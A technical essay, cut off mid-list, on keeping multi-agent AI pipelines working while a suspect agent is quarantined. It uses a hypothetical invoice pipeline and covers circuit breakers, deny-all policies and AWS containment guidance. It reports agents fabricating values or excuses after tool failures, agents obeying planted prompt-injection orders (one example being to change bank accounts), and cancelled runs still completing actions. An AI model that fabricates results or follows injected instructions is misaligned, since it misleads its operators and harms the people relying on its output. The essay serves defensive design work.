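# Keeping multi-agent pipelines running while one AI agent is quarantined

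## Why quarantining one agent can stall the rest, and the four tools used against it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads a task, chooses a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and continues until it has finished. Agents now read files, browse the web, edit stored data and coordinate with other agents, according to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems.

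Companies often put several agents on one job. In a pipeline, some agents work on what others produce. An orchestrator, which can be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns the tasks and routes the messages. In Anthropic's Research system, for example, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to specialised subagents that run in parallel.

Agents take in instructions and data through the same channel, as text, and can confuse the two, a weakness that ordinary programs mostly lack. An agent reading a web page or document may obey a command that someone has planted in it. This attack is called prompt injection.

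In a hypothetical company, supplier invoices pass through four kinds of agent. A reader extracts the amount and bank account from each invoice, a checker verifies them, a payment agent pays the invoice and a ledger agent records the payment. Reading is the slow step, so the company runs four replicas of the reader, all with the same model, role and tools. Each replica handles 10 invoices a minute, which gives the stage a capacity of 40, and 32 invoices arrive a minute. One replica, reader 3, reads an invoice containing planted instructions, for example to change the bank account number on every later invoice. Monitoring then detects odd behaviour in reader 3. Nobody knows yet whether the planted instructions worked, so reader 3 is only a suspect agent.

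### What quarantine takes away

Quarantine cuts a suspect agent off from its tools, credentials, shared memory and messages, while keeping its state for investigators. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against simply stopping the agent's process, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. It also warns against losing the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, which are evidence, so its procedure saves a copy of them before revoking anything.

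AWS wants all this to happen automatically and within minutes, because instructions or false content that make one agent misbehave can spread to others. Agents forward and summarise one another's messages and store them in shared memory, and as Jing and colleagues point out, one local failure can become a failure of the whole system. But a fast, automatic quarantine will sometimes isolate a healthy agent. AWS itself notes that generic alarm thresholds produce false alarms. A mistaken quarantine can disrupt the pipeline as much as a justified one, without any benefit.

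### Waiting, failing and improvising

A dependent is any agent or workflow that needs the suspect agent's output to continue. In the invoice pipeline, the checker is a dependent of the readers, and the payment and ledger agents are dependents further downstream. When reader 3 stops answering, its dependents have three options, all bad.

If the orchestrator has no record of the quarantine and shares the work out evenly, it keeps sending reader 3 a quarter of the invoices, 8 a minute. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, explains that in ordinary software a call to another machine can hang until a time limit expires, and that many callers waiting on one unresponsive service can use up resources the rest of the system needs. Suppose the orchestrator waits up to two minutes for each reply and can keep 12 requests open at once. Stuck requests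 pile up at 8 a minute, so the orchestrator reaches its limit in less than a minute and a half. From then on, the three healthy readers spend much of their time idle.

A workflow usually stops when it receives an error its designers didn't plan for, and everything else in the same batch may stop too. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice.

The other agents can also improvise. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model that lacks a number can make up a plausible one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, with different prompts, agents answered dishonestly after between 10% and 25% of tool failures. They either stated a value they didn't have or made up an excuse for not giving one. How often this happened depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response openly signalled the failure. The study audited nine production prompts, and none specified what an agent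 should do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly found that the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Agents reported failure honestly after hard denials, but fabricated in up to 38% of cases when a fault returned partial data.

These experiments tested broken tools rather than quarantined agents, but to the checker a missing reader looks much like a broken tool. If the results carry over, the orchestrator should answer requests for reader 3's work with an explicit refusal. Passing on reader 3's half-finished work would be the worst choice, because partial data is what prompts fabrication.

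Improvisation happens in live systems as well. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page in place of the day's news signals. The model downstream turned the error text into an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" and found four among the 22. The system had circuit breakers, 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, yet people reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, often by noticing that a message looked strange. Wu counted only incidents that the automated indicators had missed, so the figure doesn't measure how well the checks work overall.

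### Four tools from ordinary software

Engineers who run large computer systems faced the waiting problem long before language models, and they developed most of the four tools used against it. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* popularised two of these tools. Hunt (2007), in *Cascading Failures*, recommended the book when it was new and described a pattern that fits quarantine rather well, in which a small failure sets off a faulty recovery procedure that makes things worse.

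#### Circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is a switch in front of a component that stops calls to it after a trigger and controls when calls resume. Nygard took the idea from house wiring, where, as O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, an extract from the book, recounts, people plugged in too many appliances and the wires in the walls grew hot enough to catch fire. The software version has three states, and the names follow the electrical sense, in which a closed circuit is one that carries current. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes them as follows:

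- Closed: calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer.
- Open: every call fails at once with an error, and nothing reaches the component. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
- Half-open: a limited number of trial calls go through. If enough of them succeed in a row, the breaker closes and resets its count. If any one fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

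An open breaker makes calls fail quickly and explicitly, so the caller can do something else. Microsoft's suggestions include trying an alternative, returning a default value, and recording the requests in a journal to replay later. An administrator can also force the breaker open by hand.

In the invoice pipeline, a breaker that trips after five time-outs would open about two and a half minutes after reader 3 stopped responding. By then the orchestrator's 12 requests would have been stuck for a minute or so, so the breaker would open too late to prevent the jam. A shorter time limit would help, and so would a quarantine procedure that opens the breaker without waiting for time-outs.

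#### Bulkhead

A bulkhead is a partition of workers, credentials or memory that keeps trouble in one part from using up or corrupting the rest. The term comes from ships, where bulkheads divide the hull into watertight compartments so that a hole floods only one of them. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, from the second edition of Nygard's book, gives the example of four independent servers, where a hardware failure in one can't affect the others. The orchestrator could do the same by reserving three of its 12 open requests for each reader. Reader 3's three would get stuck, but the other nine would keep working, even before any breaker had tripped.

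Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* also lists a security benefit of partitioning, which helps confine a break-in to one compartment. For agents, this is probably the more important benefit. If all four readers log in through one shared account, revoking reader 3's credentials stops the other three as well, and if they share one memory, they can all see anything false that reader 3 wrote there. Partitioning is less efficient, because a reserved request slot or a dedicated machine can sit unused while another compartment is overloaded. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* recommends accepting this inefficiency, at least for important agents, because one busy agent drawing on a shared pool can starve the rest of resources.

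#### Failover

Failover means moving work from an unavailable agent to another that can do it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly, as an automatic switch to a standby system "upon the failure or abnormal termination" of the active one.

A replica or a fallback agent can stand in for a quarantined agent. A replica can take over with no loss of skill, and the company already has three, although together they read only 30 of the 32 invoices that arrive each minute. They also share reader 3's model and role, so a planted text that worked on reader 3 will quite likely work on them. A fallback agent is a different and often simpler agent or procedure, such as a program that can read invoices only in a few standard layouts. Such a program may be immune to planted text because it doesn't follow instructions in what it reads, but it will handle fewer invoices or make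 more mistakes. The fallback can also be a person. AWS advises companies that build critical processes on AI to keep both fallback systems and staff ready for when the agents are offline.

#### Dead-letter queue

When a quarantine begins, there are always some in-flight messages, which are messages sent to or by the suspect agent that haven't been fully processed. Examples are an invoice waiting for reader 3, or an extracted record that reader 3 has sent but the checker hasn't opened. A dead-letter queue holds messages that could not be processed or must not be delivered. The idea comes from software that passes messages between business systems. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Dead Letter Channel* states that the messaging system may move a message there when it "cannot or should not" deliver it.

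Amazon's queueing service uses the usual mechanism. When a worker fetches a message, the service hides it from the other workers, and the worker deletes it once the job is done. If the worker crashes first, the message reappears after a time limit and another worker can fetch it (in the invoice example, a second reader now reads the planted text). The service counts these deliveries and moves the message to the dead-letter queue when they reach a limit the operator chooses. According to AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*, engineers can then examine the message, work out what went wrong and send it back to be processed. AWS advises against using a dead-letter queue where exact order matters, because a message that leaves the line and returns later will be out of order. For example, a refund could reach a ledger before the payment it refunds.

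Developers have already applied the older tools to agents. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source framework for running small language models as agents, with circuit breakers and bulkheads among its standard reliability features.

### A crashed agent and a compromised one

Engineers built these tools for components that crash or slow down. Software can detect a crash with a timeout because the component stops responding, but a compromised agent may still respond promptly and in the right format with a wrong answer.

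Reader 3 might return each invoice within six seconds, with every field filled in but the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. A breaker counts that as a success. AWS's architecture blog tells developers of agent systems to have breakers monitor failure rates and delays, but reader 3 is neither failing nor slow. Failover, as NIST defines it, responds to a failure or termination, and neither has happened. The dead-letter queue stays empty because the checker receives and processes the record without trouble. Only the bulkhead needs no trigger, since the partition is already in place, but it doesn't stop a false record from passing through the same channel as true ones.

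The breaker's half-open state undermines a quarantine because its trial calls test only whether the component responds, and a compromised agent still responds. Forcing the breaker open by hand only delays these calls, because in Microsoft's description doing so restarts the timer, and the breaker allows trial calls again when the timer expires. The operator therefore has to disable the timer or block the agent another way, and base readmission on evidence other than a working connection.

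*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies systems whose faulty parts send false and conflicting information, and compares those parts to traitors among generals who must agree on a plan by messenger. If the messages carry no unforgeable signature, the loyal generals can agree only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so three generals can't cope with even one traitor. The paper concludes that protection against arbitrary misbehaviour seems inherently to require a lot of resources, and that the only way to reduce this requirement is to assume something about how parts fail, for example that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Circuit breakers and automatic failover need fewer resources because they make roughly that assumption.

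The slower alternative is to compute each result several times and take a majority vote. If all four readers read every invoice, the stage handles 10 invoices a minute, but 32 arrive. Voting would also do little against planted text, because all four readers would read the same planted line. Lamport and colleagues state that when the input itself is bad, their methods can guarantee only that every processor uses the same bad input.

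Checking answers more closely does not catch every fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on tool responses that were well formed and reported success but contained a wrong number. It found that no check on such a response alone can reveal the fault, and that unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspicious value reduced this only to 70.1%, even though many agents mentioned the warning. Telling the agent that it could answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2%, and having the surrounding software withhold the value reduced it to 1.7%. These results give the invoice company a reason to withhold reader 3's output entirely, since the checker might still use output labeled "possibly compromised". However, the gain came from abstaining, and an invoice goes unpaid if every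 agent abstains on it.

The harm a wrong message does depends on what later agents can see. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a four-stage pipeline on 120 arithmetic word problems, with each stage seeing only the previous stage's output. When they put a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's message, accuracy fell from between 57% and 83% to about 20% on three of four small open models. The fourth model's accuracy was too low even without the fault for them to detect a drop. When the later stages could also see the original problem, accuracy on the other three models rose to between 57% and 60% despite the fault.

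So a checker that can open the original invoice is much more likely to catch a false account number than one that sees only the reader's record. But opening the invoice also exposes the checker to the planted text, which is one of several ways an infection can spread.

Bu and colleagues also compared a wrong message with an empty one, which is close to the choice an operator faces with a suspect agent. When every later stage could see the original problem, replacing the wrong message with a fixed, uninformative line raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on one model and 12.5 on another. They detected no difference on the other two models. The test used arithmetic problems, which are very different from invoices, and the later stages could rebuild what was missing. Where later stages can do that, an empty message from a suspect agent seems no worse than a wrong one, and sometimes much better.

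That favours cutting reader 3 off early, on suspicion, which leaves the company with two problems to weigh. The first is lost work, because invoices wait or go missing while the stage is short of a reader, and a weaker fallback makes errors. The second is that the replacement may be infected too. It needs the invoices reader 3 was working on, and perhaps reader 3's notes and messages, and any of these may contain the planted instructions. A replacement that inherits more of this material can take over the work sooner but is also more likely to be infected.

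## Amazon's quarantine procedure: circuit breakers around a suspect agent

The AWS guidance on containing a suspect agent is part of the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommended practices for building agent systems on Amazon's cloud. It combines a quarantine with circuit breakers in the components that depend on the agent, so that work moves elsewhere when the agent is cut off. AWS promises isolation within minutes, but the guidance contains no measurements, including test results, a false-alarm rate or a figure for lost work, so an operator has to judge the procedure by its logic.

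The steps are:

1. Baseline: the operator picks a few measurements for each agent and records their normal range.
2. Alarm: monitoring software raises an alarm when a measurement leaves that range by more than a set amount.
3. Snapshot: an automatic script copies the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations to storage.
4. Deny-all policy: the script attaches a rule to the agent's role that refuses every action. The role itself stays in place for investigators.
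5. Broadcast: the script announces the quarantine to the workflows that depend on the agent.
6. Fallback: the dependents' circuit breakers open, and each workflow takes a prepared alternative path instead of stopping with an error.
7. Restoration: several people approve the agent's return, through a procedure that leaves a record.

The first step probably matters most for catching an agent like reader 3. AWS suggests starting with general categories, such as how often an agent calls other services and how much data it reads, and then choosing measurements that suit the agent's job. For a customer-support agent, one could be the number of emails it sends. For an invoice reader, a sensible one would be how often the bank account in its record differs from the one the company has on file. Reader 3 makes the same number of calls and reads the same amount of data as before, so the general measurements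 would miss it.

AWS also recommends automatically scoring the agent's work on measures such as correctness and choice of tools, because the scores may drop before any other alarm goes off. AWS's baselines adjust to normal variation, which reduces false alarms, but they may also adjust to an attack that starts small and grows slowly. In separate guidance on business continuity, AWS suggests scanning stored logs for this kind of slow shift.

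### Why the procedure revokes permissions

An agent on AWS acts through a role, an identity with its own permissions. When the agent takes on the role, it starts a session and receives temporary credentials, which it presents with each request. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, these credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. Stopping reader 3's process doesn't shorten that period, so any credentials an attacker has copied keep working on another machine until they expire. If reader 3 restarts, it also gets a new session with the same permissions.

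Cancelling the sessions isn't enough either. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks every session begun before a cut-off, which falls about 30 seconds after someone presses it. Sessions that begin later work normally, so a reader that restarts after a minute has all its permissions again. A deny-all policy blocks both old and new sessions, because AWS checks a role's permissions at every request.

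The policy governs only requests to AWS. If an agent also holds a password for an outside service, such as a bank's payment system, that password still works until someone cancels it with the bank. Saul (2026) reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that many credentials created for AI systems never appear in the inventories that security teams use during an incident. Saul, who heads the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends listing these credentials in advance, each with a human owner and a tested way to revoke it.

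A deny-all policy can also block too much, because it stops all four readers if they share a role. The stage then falls behind by 32 invoices a minute instead of 2. The simplest solution is to give each reader its own role. This would also help investigators, since AWS warns that a shared account makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

A company that wants to keep a shared role can deny a single session, which AWS can identify by several labels. The session name can change if the agent uses its role to take on another role, but the source identity stays the same throughout the chain of roles. Someone has to set the source identity when the session starts, so the company has to arrange this before an incident.

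Short-lived credentials offer partial protection. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. This limits how long stolen credentials are useful, but an agent that can still take on its role can get new ones.

### What reader 3 can still do during the snapshot

The snapshot comes before the deny-all policy, so reader 3 keeps all its permissions until the snapshot is done. During that time it can read more invoices, write to shared memory and send records to the checker. The checker has no basis for refusing them, because the broadcast comes last.

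Suppose the snapshot takes one minute. Reader 3 receives 8 invoices a minute, so about 8 more records may reach the checker after the alarm. The script then attaches the policy and sends the broadcast, and the orchestrator stops giving reader 3 work. But AWS warns that a policy change can take a few minutes to take effect. If it takes three minutes, reader 3 can use its tools for about four minutes after the alarm. During the last three, it receives no new invoices but can still alter files or shared memory.

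The invoice company could close part of this gap by changing the order, so that the orchestrator stops sending work to reader 3 and stops accepting its records as soon as the alarm sounds. Neither step touches reader 3's memory, so the snapshot would still capture the evidence, and both are easy to undo after a false alarm. The company would still need the deny-all policy, because a compromised agent can act without being asked.

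In Saul's experience, customers often rush to improvise containment during an incident and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt the state that later stages rely on, and isolating a shared data store can take down a whole production system. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component in advance, listing the ways to contain it, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

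### Error triggers and security triggers

The same guide describes a circuit breaker for ordinary faults. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends one for every external dependency and gives these example settings:

- open when 50% of calls in a 60-second window return errors
- open after five consecutive timeouts
- try the component again every 30 seconds

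The breaker's state is in a fast data store that every agent can read, so when one agent finds a fault, the others don't have to find it themselves.

These settings work reasonably well if reader 3 crashes, but they never trip the breaker if it is compromised and still replies normally. The orchestrator gets back eight complete records in a 60-second window, so the error rate is zero, even if all eight contain the attacker's bank account.

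Counting the checker's rejections as errors would not reliably fix this, because the breaker would open only after the checker rejected four of reader 3's eight records in a minute. If the planted instructions apply only to large invoices, perhaps one record in eight is false, an error rate of 12.5% at most. A 10% threshold could catch that, but a single blurry scan in a minute would also open the breaker. A security trigger therefore needs a measurement that is almost always normal in a healthy agent and clearly abnormal in a compromised one. The agent's own baseline is more useful for this than a general error count.

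The two kinds of breaker also need different ways of closing. Suppose the broadcast opens the orchestrator's ordinary breaker for reader 3. After 30 seconds, the breaker sends reader 3 a trial invoice. The deny-all policy may not have taken effect yet, and if it takes three minutes, there is time for about six trials. Reader 3 answers the first one. If the breaker needs only one success, it closes, and reader 3 resumes processing invoices half a minute after its quarantine began. Requiring three successes in a row would delay this by about a minute.

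Once the policy is in force, a trial will fail if reader 3 needs AWS permissions. It may still succeed if the orchestrator sends the invoice as text in the message and reader 3 can answer without calling anything. AWS requires several people to approve a restoration, which in principle rules out readmitting reader 3 just because a trial succeeded, but its procedure doesn't specify how the dependents' breakers should close. It is probably safest to use a separate quarantine flag that has no timer and that only the restoration procedure can clear. The orchestrator would check this flag first and consult the ordinary breaker only if the flag is off.

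A circuit breaker can also cover too much of a system. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, objects in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones, when large systems are built to keep failures partial. His example is a database that splits customer records across three machines by first letter. If the machine for A to H becomes overloaded, a breaker in front of the whole database must either stay closed, which makes it useless, or open and cut off customers whose machines are working.

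The same thing happens if the invoice company puts one breaker in front of the entire reading stage. When one reader crashes, a quarter of the calls fail, which is below the 50% threshold, so the breaker stays closed. When two crash, half the calls fail and the breaker opens, which also cuts off the two healthy readers. Brooker doubts that callers usually know enough about a system's internals to avoid this. Here the orchestrator chooses which reader gets each invoice, so it can keep one breaker per reader. The broadcast should likewise name reader 3 rather than just "the reader".

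### Most quarantines may hit healthy agents

Compromised agents are presumably rare, so most of the sessions that an automatic trigger flags can be healthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 agent sessions are compromised, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy sessions. It would flag about 100 healthy sessions and 9 or 10 compromised ones.

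The detector then catches 9.5 compromised sessions on average. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 healthy ones, which is 99.9. Of about 109 quarantines, roughly 100 hit healthy agents, or 91%. In general, if a fraction $p$ of sessions is compromised, the detector catches a fraction $s$ of those, and it flags a fraction $f$ of healthy sessions, the share of quarantines that hit healthy agents is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}$$

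Catching more of the compromised sessions barely changes this. Even if a detector caught all 10, 91% of its quarantines would hit healthy agents. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, lowering that share to 51%.

Another option is to require two detectors to agree. If both had the rates above and their mistakes were independent, they would together flag about 9 compromised sessions and one healthy one. In practice their mistakes won't be fully independent. For example, a batch of invoices from a new supplier could trigger false alarms from every detector at once. AWS recommends collecting alarms from several sources in one place so that investigators can compare them.

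An automatic trigger can be worthwhile even if most of its quarantines are mistaken. In this example, the company carries out about 11.5 quarantines for each compromised session it catches, so the trigger is worth using if catching that session prevents more harm than those quarantines cause.

Quarantining one reader for an hour creates a backlog of 120 invoices. When the reader returns, the stage has spare capacity for 8 invoices a minute and clears the backlog in 15 minutes. Even a dozen such delays probably cost less than a few large payments to a thief, so automatic quarantine looks worthwhile for a reader. The decision is harder for the payment agent. If the company runs only one, an hour's quarantine holds up all 1,920 invoices that arrive in that time, and some suppliers may charge for late payment. But a compromised payment agent could also do the most damage.

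*Agentic security*, a post on AWS's security blog, recommends a tiered response, in which software contains some behaviours immediately and people decide how to handle others. It also describes an agent as particularly risky if it has access to sensitive data, can communicate with the outside world and reads untrusted content. For the invoice company, tiers could mean that any alarm on a reader agent stops work from going to it, while an alarm on the payment agent holds only payments to changed bank accounts until a person has looked at them.

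Frequent false alarms also wear down the people who approve restorations. If ten of every eleven quarantined agents turn out to be healthy, reviewers may start approving restorations out of habit and restore the faulty agent too. Attackers can also target the trigger to halt work. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this for safety checks that agents must pass before they act.

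### How agents cope when something stays unavailable

An open breaker quickly refuses calls from dependents, but after a quarantine it may keep refusing them for hours. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with lasting faults of this kind in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The team's program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools and can delay, drop or corrupt the tools' replies, or replace them with errors.

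To make the faults realistic, the team used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and set the mix of faults to match. Faults that recur on every call until someone fixes them made up 91.3% of the mix, and explicit error messages made up 71.2%. The experiment is therefore a fairly good match for a quarantine, in which an agent keeps getting the same refusal.

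The experiment had 1,350 runs, with each of 25 tasks run three times for every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions (no injector, an injector that did nothing and an injector with faults switched on). Another language model graded the results. With faults, the mean score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In some runs, no fault occurred, for example because the agent didn't call a tool. Excluding those runs, the score fell by 67%.

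Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished with faults, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95–100% without. An operator who watched only for crashed workflows would have noticed little, although the work had become much worse.

The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model. It also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), though chance could explain that difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model.

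Judging by their recorded reasoning, the agents did badly because they treated lasting faults as temporary. They guessed that they had used the wrong format and tried again with small changes. In one run about car prices, all three tools had denied access. The agent noted in its reasoning that it could stop, but it continued until it ran out of turns. In the worst case, an agent tried the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

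Few agents covered up the fault with an answer from memory. The team found plausible answers without tool evidence in 6% of the runs with faults, but nearly as many in the runs without faults, and most of those agents had never called a tool. This fits the earlier finding that agents report hard denials fairly honestly. The bigger problem with an explicit refusal seems to be wasted effort and missing work.

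Losses varied widely by task. Scores fell by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do without a tool, and by 97% on a task that needed live data about games. Reading an invoice is more like the game-data task, since a model can't supply the contents of an invoice it hasn't processed.

Iannillo and colleagues tested only two models, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, and no multi-agent tasks. People are also more likely to report persistent faults than brief ones, so the mix of faults is probably harsher than in everyday operation. The size of the drop may differ in an invoice pipeline or with stronger models. I expect the retrying to be the more general problem, because an agent can't tell from a bare "access denied" message how long the denial will last.

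The orchestrator has that information once the broadcast arrives, so it should make the decision instead of the model. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* supports this approach by having software sort failures as they happen, retry the temporary ones and send the rest to a fallback or a person. Permission denials should go to a fallback or a person because the same call will fail however often an agent repeats it.

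The choice of framework may matter too. Agents built with LangChain, a popular open-source framework, lost somewhat less performance under faults than agents built with the other two frameworks. But the evidence is weak, and agents built with one of the other frameworks made over three times as many tool calls as the LangChain agents, so they also encountered more faults.

### The case against fallback paths

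AWS's procedure relies on each dependent having a safe fallback path. Yet *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an AWS essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, argues against fallbacks and says Amazon almost never uses them. A fallback may sit unused for months or years, so its bugs stay hidden until an emergency. It is hard to test because the conditions that trigger it are hard to reproduce. It is also usually worse than the main method in some way, or the company would use it all the time.

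Gabrielson's main example is an outage at Amazon's retail website in about 2001. The site had started showing shipping speeds for each product. The data came from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle the website's traffic, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, and because the warehouses used the same database, fulfilment centres worldwide stopped as well. Without the fallback to direct queries, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

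The invoice company could repeat this mistake. Suppose engineers have sized its fallback, the simple program that reads standard layouts, to replace one reader at 8 invoices a minute. If all four readers share a role, a deny-all policy on that role stops them all, and the program receives 32 invoices a minute. Falling back to people can also fail, because, as AWS warns in its business-continuity guidance, staff may no longer have the skills to take over work that agents normally do.

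AWS wants operators to test the whole containment procedure every quarter, including the isolation, the circuit breakers and the snapshot. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* calls for operators to introduce faults deliberately at least monthly. Each test needs written criteria for which fallback should start, how much quality may drop and how long recovery should take, and a failed test should block the release of new software. Every quarter, the operations team also holds a "game day", when it causes failures on purpose and practises its response under time pressure.

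These tests partly address the objection, because they would catch a fallback that doesn't start or that stopped working after a software update. But the monthly tests run outside production, and the game days run in environments that only resemble it. Gabrielson points out that simulating a cache failure wouldn't have revealed the 2001 problem, which occurred only when many machines had failures at once. Similarly, a quarterly test that quarantines one reader would pass at the invoice company without revealing the overload. The company would also need to test losing all four readers at full volume.

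Gabrielson recommends running the fallback all the time in production and treating its results as equally valid, which makes it a form of failover. The invoice company could send some standard-layout invoices through both a reader and the simple program every day. This would show how often the program makes mistakes, and a disagreement about a bank account would be an early sign of a compromised reader. The company would pay to read those invoices twice, and it would still have no daily check on invoices in unusual layouts, because the program can't read them. Those invoices would have to wait for a healthy reader or a person.

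## Removing one agent of sixteen from a running simulation: bulkheads and spare capacity

One experiment has timed the removal of a single agent from a working group, which AWS's guidance only describes. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) ran 16 agents side by side, froze all of them in one run and killed one in another. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the security software under test.

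The software is meant for supercomputers, where one command from an agent can commit thousands of machine-hours, but the tests ran on a single machine. All 16 agents used the same small 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on one graphics processor. Each agent had to find the pressure of a simulated fluid at the temperature assigned to that agent, by launching LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, and averaging figures from the log. No agent needed another's answer, so the group is more like the four invoice readers than a reader and its checker.

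A supervisor program wraps each agent and lets it run only while it holds a lease, a permission that lasts 10 seconds unless renewed. At least three of the four coordinator programs must agree to grant a lease. If an agent's lease runs out, its supervisor freezes the agent and everything it has launched. If the coordinators evict the agent, or its security device reports tampering, the supervisor kills them all instead.

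### Freezing sixteen agents and killing one

Metere froze the agents by killing two of the four coordinators, which blocked all lease renewals. All 16 agents stopped 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, along with the four simulations then running. They stayed frozen for 10.2 seconds. No agent sent a request to the model during the freeze, although one request sent earlier still completed. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted, and all 16 ran to the end.

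In the other run, Metere deleted a file that stood in for agent 5's security device while agent 5's simulation was running. The simulation was gone 58 milliseconds later. The coordinators recorded one eviction, and the other 15 agents ran to the end. The kill was much faster than the freeze because the supervisor checks the device directly every 100 milliseconds. The freeze had to wait for the leases to expire, so every agent could still act for almost eight seconds after the coordinators failed.

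The other agents ran to the end after the eviction, but the experiment doesn't show whether their work suffered, because Metere scored answers only in runs without a freeze or an eviction. In the best of those runs, 5 of 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the figure in their own log.

The other agents kept running because they were independent. When the 16 processes were parts of one simulation, removing process 5 ended the whole job, since the others couldn't continue the calculation without it. Even for the independent agents, Metere had to switch off a default setting that ends the whole job when one process dies. An invoice company should check its orchestrator for a similar default.

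Neither killing nor freezing an agent is quite a quarantine. Killing it destroys the memory that investigators want. Freezing preserves the memory, but by default Metere's software evicts an agent that has renewed no lease for about two lease lengths, or 20 seconds here, and an evicted identity can never return. The mass freeze caused no evictions because the software measures time by counting the coordinators' decisions, which had stopped. To freeze one agent for a 90-minute investigation, the operator would have to raise the limit first.

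The software also doesn't evict agents for behaving oddly. Metere gave four of the agents planted orders to start a 64-process job and archive the user's home directory. Over five runs, a filter on launch commands refused all 24 launches that resulted from these orders and allowed all 108 legitimate ones, but the agents that had obeyed kept running. To remove them, an operator would have to approve the eviction by hand.

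### What real agents broke

Real agents exposed six defects that Metere's scripted tests had missed. Three of them could affect a quarantine in almost any pipeline:

- Stop signals reached the agent but not the simulation it had launched, which ran in a separate session. Stopping the agent would have left its work running. The supervisor now finds every process the agent has started and signals all of them.
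- With 16 agents sharing one graphics processor, a reply from the model could take minutes to begin. In one run, a default limit of 120 seconds cut off most of the agents' first turns. A circuit breaker that counts time-outs would have treated these healthy agents as faulty.
- One command waited forever for input and kept its agent's process alive. This happened to two agents in one run, for 941 and 1,461 seconds. An orchestrator that watches only whether a process exists would have counted both as busy.

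The other three were simpler. The agents received no tools at first, the configuration file rejected the launch filter's settings, and the filter didn't recognise the option that keeps a job running after one process dies.

### Stop commands inside agent frameworks

Metere's supervisor stops an agent from outside, through the operating system. Developers can also use the stop commands that agent frameworks provide, but these are less reliable than their names suggest. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval pauses, cancellation and time limits in six widely used frameworks. The test programs were small and used no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

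None of the six frameworks fully prevented actions after a stop. In every framework that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action could go ahead while the first was waiting. Cancelled runs could still complete an action after the framework had reported the cancellation. Results differed by framework and by how a tool ran. Tools running in a separate thread tended to continue, while some written to be interruptible stopped properly.

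If the invoice company only cancels reader 3's run, reader 3 may still deliver one last record. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action with outside effects must pass through. The gate blocked every violation in Khan's tests, but this depends on no tool having another route to the outside. The risk of a late record is another reason for the orchestrator to refuse reader 3's records as soon as the alarm sounds, though any action already under way will still need sorting out afterwards.

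### What the readers must not share

Removing reader 3 cleanly also depends on what it shares with the other readers, some of which is easy to overlook. In Metere's system, every lease lapses whenever an agent joins or leaves. When Metere ran the agents with a real security device, about 28 processes had to renew their leases at once through that device, which signs about 20 requests a second. Some requests missed their one-second deadline, and eight processes froze for about a second. Evicting one agent could trigger the same surge of renewals.

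The invoice company would need to separate at least five things:

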